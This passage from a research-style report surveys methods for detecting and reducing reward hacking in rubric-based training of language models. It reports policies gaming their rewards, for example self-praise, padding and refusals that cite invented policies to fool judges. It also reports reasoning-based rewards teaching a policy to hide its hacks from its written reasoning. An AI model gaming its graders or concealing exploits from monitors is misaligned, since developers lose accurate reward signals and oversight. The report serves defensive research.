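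A simple penalty based on the probe did not help in either task. The improved versions flagged more responses, used easier problems, and had either a stronger LLM monitor or a probe that dropped responses. In the medical task, the LLM version reduced hacking by 23.2 percentage points and the probe version by 22.4, to about the level of a policy trained without the loophole. In the biography task, the LLM version reduced hacking by 86.2 points, but the probe version reduced it by only 9. The probe detected 68% of the hallucinations in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the policy's training.

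The researchers knew each loophole in advance and could describe the general behavior to the monitor, which a developer training on thousands of rubrics often can't do. The results also come from one small model, which answered without written reasoning.

### Rewards that depend on written reasoning

A reward that depends on a policy's written reasoning can teach the policy to stop mentioning an exploit. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates this effect from an existing small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

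During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that training on the reasoning caused the change.

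The drop in the percentage of hacks mentioned in the reasoning overstates how much the model hid. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone reading the reasoning would still have seen most hacks, but would have missed about four times as many as before.

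In rubric training, a developer can reduce this risk by showing the judge only the final answer. The developer can still read the reasoning to find exploits, as long as its content doesn't affect the reward.

### Choosing among the three

None of these studies compares the three approaches directly, but their costs and weaknesses are different enough to guide a choice.

| Approach | Extra cost | Best suited to | How it can fail |
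|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping criteria at random | Almost none | Tricks that satisfy a few criteria in a long rubric | An essential criterion is missing at some steps |
| Writing new criteria | Several model calls per prompt at each step, plus more criteria to grade | Rubric gaps that appear during training | The new criterion is faulty, or the comparison misses a habit |
| Penalizing flagged responses | One monitor check per response | Exploits that the developer can describe | The policy learns to evade the monitor |

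Dropout is a sensible first choice for long rubrics because it adds little overhead, but it does almost nothing for short ones. If a rubric has four criteria and must keep three, dropout can remove only one at a time, and each one is likely to matter.

If a careful reader finds that bad answers deserve their high scores under the rubric as written, the developer needs new criteria, because dropout or a better monitor can't supply the missing ones. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a policy's answers got worse even with a strong judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that methods such as dropout leave the rubric's defects in place, so a developer can combine them with repairs made before training.

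Penalties make the most sense for a known exploit that a monitor can recognize in the response, such as a false claim to have met every criterion. They are riskier when the exploit works by persuading the judge, because it may persuade the monitor too. The invented policies that fooled gpt-oss-120b would probably also have fooled a monitor built on the same model. When a short program can detect the exploit, as it can when the response is only a colon, the program is a better choice than an LLM because the model being trained can't persuade it.

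All three approaches make the training reward harder to interpret. A score can rise because the remaining criteria are easier, or fall because the rubric has become stricter. The developer should therefore keep grading a separate set of prompts against one fixed rubric, preferably with a judge not used in training, and use those scores to decide when to stop.

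## Checking whether a higher score means a better model

A score can rise because answers improved, because the judge makes mistakes, or because the rubric lacks a criterion. Telling these causes apart takes several checks, since each check misses some faults. The table lists five, from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read high-scoring answers | Empty answers, self-praise, fake instructions, obviously bad advice | Rare exploits and mistakes the reader doesn't recognize |
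| Track length and repeated phrases | Padding, stock openings and closings, collapse to a few words | Changes in meaning |
| Re-score with a reference judge | Judge errors that the reference judge doesn't make | Rubric gaps and shared errors |
| Compare answers without the rubric | Rubric gaps | Text that fools both judges |
| Ask qualified people | Any of these faults, including errors that every judge makes | Rare faults, because people can read only a small sample |

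All five need the starting model's answers for comparison. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the medical policy's score on the physicians' separate criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps of a repeat experiment and ended at 23.8. A developer whose first saved checkpoint was step 50 would have missed more than half of the decline.

### Reading and counting

The highest-scoring answers are the best ones to read, because training reinforces them. If 10% of them use an exploit, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one that does. If only 1% do, the chance is 18%, so finding none in the sample is weak evidence that rare exploits are absent.

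A script can list the most common openings and endings at each checkpoint. In CHERRL, the test environment with planted judge biases, one policy learned to end medical answers by inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more. Another filled its answers with the word "empower". Counting common phrases could have revealed both habits to someone who didn't know which words the judge favored.

A change in answer length is a reason to read more answers, but it doesn't show whether quality has changed. Mahmoud and colleagues found that average answer length in medicine grew 4.1-fold with the weak judge and 2.8-fold with the strong one. Scores can also rise as answers get shorter. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on prompts with detailed instructions. The number of validation answers with full marks rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, while average length fell from 1,097 to 733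 tokens. Padding is therefore unlikely to explain that gain, though the policy could have found another exploit.

### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues, who built CHERRL, also built an agent to do this reading. The agent is a language model with tools for sampling answers, running Python and tracking hypotheses. It reads the rubrics and a copy of the training log that contains each step's prompts, answers and total scores. The copy omits the planted bonus and the separate rubric score, so the agent has only the information a developer would have in an ordinary run.

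The agent compares early answers with late ones, suggests what the policy may be exploiting, and counts how often that feature appears at steps in between. It then looks more closely at the steps where the feature began to spread. The researchers tested it on six runs in which they had already estimated the onset of hacking from the hidden scores:

| Planted bias | Task | Reference onset (range) | Agent's estimate |
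|---|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | HealthBench | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Three-part format | VerInstruct | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

The ranges come from trying different thresholds for what counts as hacking. Four of the six estimates fall within them, and the other two are five and six steps early. The errors add up to 120 steps, but 82 of those come from the three-part format, which spread so gradually that its onset is hard to define.

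All six runs contained hacking, so the test can't measure a false-alarm rate. The researchers left out two other CHERRL runs that never developed hacking and would have been a good test of this. Their comparison with general-purpose coding agents suggests that false alarms could be a problem. An agent based on Claude Haiku put the onset of self-praise on HealthBench at step 158, which was 302 steps too early, and attributed it to growing length. A developer who trusted that estimate would have discarded about 300 steps of useful training. A simpler monitor, which judged each sampled step separately, missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

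The agent can also misidentify an exploit even when it dates the onset accurately. A version using a different model put the onset of self-praise on HealthBench at step 459, one step early, but labelled the exploit a formatting template. A developer who changed the reward to discourage formatting would not have addressed the self-praise.

The agent analyzed complete logs, so the results don't show how soon it would notice hacking during a live run. But it costs only about five cents per run, so a developer could use it repeatedly and read the evidence behind each alert.

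A person can use the same method. Wang and colleagues advise finding a suspicious habit, counting it at widely spaced checkpoints, and then reading closely around the point where the count starts to rise quickly. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints isn't enough. In an exploratory test, an agent that compared only those two recognized the hacking but put its onset at step 631 instead of 116.

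### Measuring how much new credit is false

In re-scoring, a reference judge grades the same answers against the same rubric. If the two judges' scores diverge, as they did in the dropout experiments, the policy may be exploiting the training judge. But average scores mix what the policy could already do with what training has just taught it.

To separate these, Mahmoud and colleagues define an *exploitation rate*. It considers only the criteria that the training judge credits now but didn't credit at the previous checkpoint, and measures what share of their weight every reference judge rejects:

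exploitation rate = (sum of w·n·r) ÷ (sum of w·n)

Here w is a criterion's weight, n is 1 if the credit is new, and r is 1 if all the reference judges reject it. Suppose the policy answers the question about the camping stove at steps 100 and 125, with these verdicts:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Reference judges that accept, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
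| Don't burn the stove in the tent | 5 | yes | yes | 3 of 3 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3 | no | yes | 0 of 3 |
| Fire | 1 | no | yes | 3 of 3 |
| Another way to keep warm | 1 | no | yes | 1 of 3 |

The new credit has a total weight of 5. All three reference judges reject the credit for carbon monoxide, which has a weight of 3, so the exploitation rate is 3/5, or 60%. The credit for another way to keep warm doesn't count as false because one reference judge accepts it. If two rejections were enough, the rate would be 80%.

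In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science with the weak judge, but stayed below 30% with the strong one. By the end of the weak judge's medical run, about two thirds of the new credit was false by the panel's standard. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

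The trend in the rate is more informative than its level because an inconsistent judge can reject one answer and accept a similar one at the next checkpoint, which creates new credit even if the policy hasn't learned anything. The rate also doesn't measure how much new credit there is. Late in training, a rate of 65% could apply to only a few criteria, so a developer should record the total weight of the new credit too.

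### A stopping signal that needs no judge

The exploitation rate requires three expensive judges to grade answers at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the policy's probabilities. It relies on a policy scoring much higher when it can see the rubric. Before training, the panel gave the policy's medical answers 0.75 with the rubric in the prompt and 0.25 without it. During training with the weak judge, the score without the rubric never rose above 0.38.

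The calculation has four steps:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives those answers with the rubric in view.
3. Calculate it again for the same answers with only the question in view.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3.

Suppose the average is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, a gap of −0.4. If the averages at a later checkpoint are −0.9 and −1.1, the gap has shrunk to −0.2. Even without seeing the rubric, the policy is now more likely to write the kind of answer it writes with the rubric. A gap of zero would mean that seeing the rubric made no difference to how likely those answers were.

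In the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise for most of a run will usually be highly correlated, so the turning points are better evidence. The gap kept shrinking until the end of training with the strong judge, but levelled off or widened partway through with the weak one.

This suggests stopping when the gap is closest to zero. That point was within 100 steps of the panel's highest score in all four runs, while the weak judge's reward kept rising until the end or nearly so. Stopping on time made only a small difference to the panel score, so the main benefit is not having to pay for the panel. For medical policies of three sizes trained with the weak judge, stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have given up at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the highest training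 reward.

The gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it uses answers written to satisfy the rubric as the ideal. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained the medical policy with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking even though the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the starting model.

### When the reference judge is wrong too

Text that fools a training judge can also fool the reference judge, as the refusals citing invented policies did. A reference judge from the same family as the training judge is a particularly weak check. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares such a judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the physicians' criteria. The share of criteria on which the related judge passed an answer that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed rose from about a quarter before training to nearly half after. The related judge therefore made the policy's decline look smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Pro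 did.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also imperfect, as are physicians. On a measure of agreement with individual physicians' labels, it scored 0.62 and the average physician scored 0.65. The difference was larger on criteria about complex responses, where it scored 0.45 and physicians scored 0.57.

Using several reference judges doesn't help if they all apply the same incomplete rubric. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) reports a medical model's HealthBench scores as graded by its training judge and by two OpenAI models. The scores differed, but training raised them under all three judges. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't fully rule out bias in the reward. The comparison also can't rule out a rubric gap, since all three judges used the same criteria.

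A separate benchmark with its own rubric is a better check, but it can still miss a decline. HealthBench did detect one in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy trained with the weak judge, whose score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.316, even though the panel's ratings without a rubric fell slightly on HealthBench questions.

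An average score can also hide a decline on a specific topic, as it did when policies stopped naming the capitals of former states. Breaking scores down by topic makes such declines easier to find.

### Comparing answers without the rubric

A developer can look for rubric gaps by showing a judge the question and two unlabelled answers, one from the starting model and one from the trained model, and asking which would serve the user better. The judge should see each pair in both orders, since some judges favor whichever answer comes first. When Mahmoud and colleagues made this kind of comparison for their medical run, their panel usually preferred the trained model when it was given the rubric and the starting model when it wasn't.

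The result can depend heavily on the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports how often two judges preferred the untrained model, leaving out ties and verdicts that changed with the order:

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Creative writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, a developer would have concluded that training was a great success if they had used only DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, and that it had made the model worse if they had used only GPT-5.6-luna. The science policy's score on separate criteria for appropriateness fell by 11.2 points, which favors the second conclusion. When judges disagree like this and there is no such extra evidence, the right response is to ask people.

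The instructions also matter because they required these judges to consider unnecessary verbosity, which counts against long answers. Having both models answer again under the same token limit can help show how much length contributes to the preference. If the preference disappears, length was probably the reason. The test is imperfect because one model may still use much more of the limit than the other.

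Sometimes a developer can judge the result of a model's output instead of the output itself. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses rubrics to train a model that rewrites search queries. A separate, fixed model answered questions from the passages those queries found, and two judges scored its answers without a rubric. The models trained with rubrics did better in every comparison, but the gains were small. With three passages, one measure of answer quality rose from 0.743 to 0.755. This kind of test is harder to exploit because the trained model doesn't write the text that the judges read.

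### Asking qualified people

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* contains the most detailed human study of a rubric-trained model in this report. The researchers recruited 25 machine learning experts to compare two research plans for each of 100 goals. Three experts assessed each pair, with 45 minutes for each assessment, or 225 hours in total.

| Question | Experts who preferred the trained model's plan |
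|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

Training made the plans better overall but harder to carry out. An early sign of this appeared in the automated checks, where the training judge's scores for efficient use of money and effort rose during training while those from Claude Sonnet 4, the reference judge, fell. Comparing the judges on each quality separately revealed a fault that the overall score would have hidden.

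The study doesn't show what the experts would have thought of a policy trained for longer. The two judges' overall scores began to diverge near step 120, so the researchers used the checkpoint from step 100. Later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have inflated the training judge's scores.

Experts' preferences between plans were more informative than their rubric grades. When grading, they tended to mark a criterion as met if the plan addressed it at all. They judged that the trained model met 79.8% of criteria and the starting model 73.8%, which alone wouldn't have shown that the plans had become less feasible. The experts' majority judgments also agreed only modestly with those of three leading models (Cohen's kappa 0.297). Those three models were useful for comparing averages but unreliable on individual plans.

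Experts can also judge whether a longer answer is worth the extra reading, which a rubric score doesn't show. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to advise doctors on hospital patients, using rubrics based on what each patient's care team did next. The trained model scored 84.9% on these rubrics, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5, but its answers averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with about 3,000 for GPT-5. Its biggest lead was in completeness, while GPT-5 scored slightly higher for communication. A doctor planning a patient's care may want a thorough answer, but a parent asking about a baby's fever needs a short one, so the people who judge the answers should resemble the people who will use them.

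Rubric training also accounts for less than half of the model's gain in rubric score. Training raised the score from 75.3% to 78.0%. Nagar and colleagues then merged the trained model's weights with those of the original model, which raised it to 84.9%.

Small human studies can detect only large differences. With 100 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so a 55% preference could easily be chance. A developer with a limited budget should have people judge the answers on which the automated checks disagree, plus some chosen at random, because reviewing only the disagreements would miss errors that all the checks share.

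### Reading the results together

The last three checks are most useful together. Each preference in this table is between the trained model and the starting model, and each explanation is only the first to investigate.

| Training score | Reference score, same rubric | Preference without the rubric | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Trained model | Real improvement | Have qualified people compare a random sample |
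| Up | Up | Starting model | Rubric gap | Read the answers that lost and repair the rubric |
| Up | Flat or down | Starting model | Exploited judge errors | Return to the checkpoint with the best reference score and improve the judge |
| Up | Flat | Trained model | An overly strict reference judge, or gains the rubric doesn't cover | Have a person check the disputed criteria |
| Up | Up | Judges disagree | Judges that value different things, such as brevity | Ask people who resemble the users |
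| Up | Up | Judges prefer the trained model, people the starting one | An error that all the judges share | Find what fooled the judges and use people to check for it |
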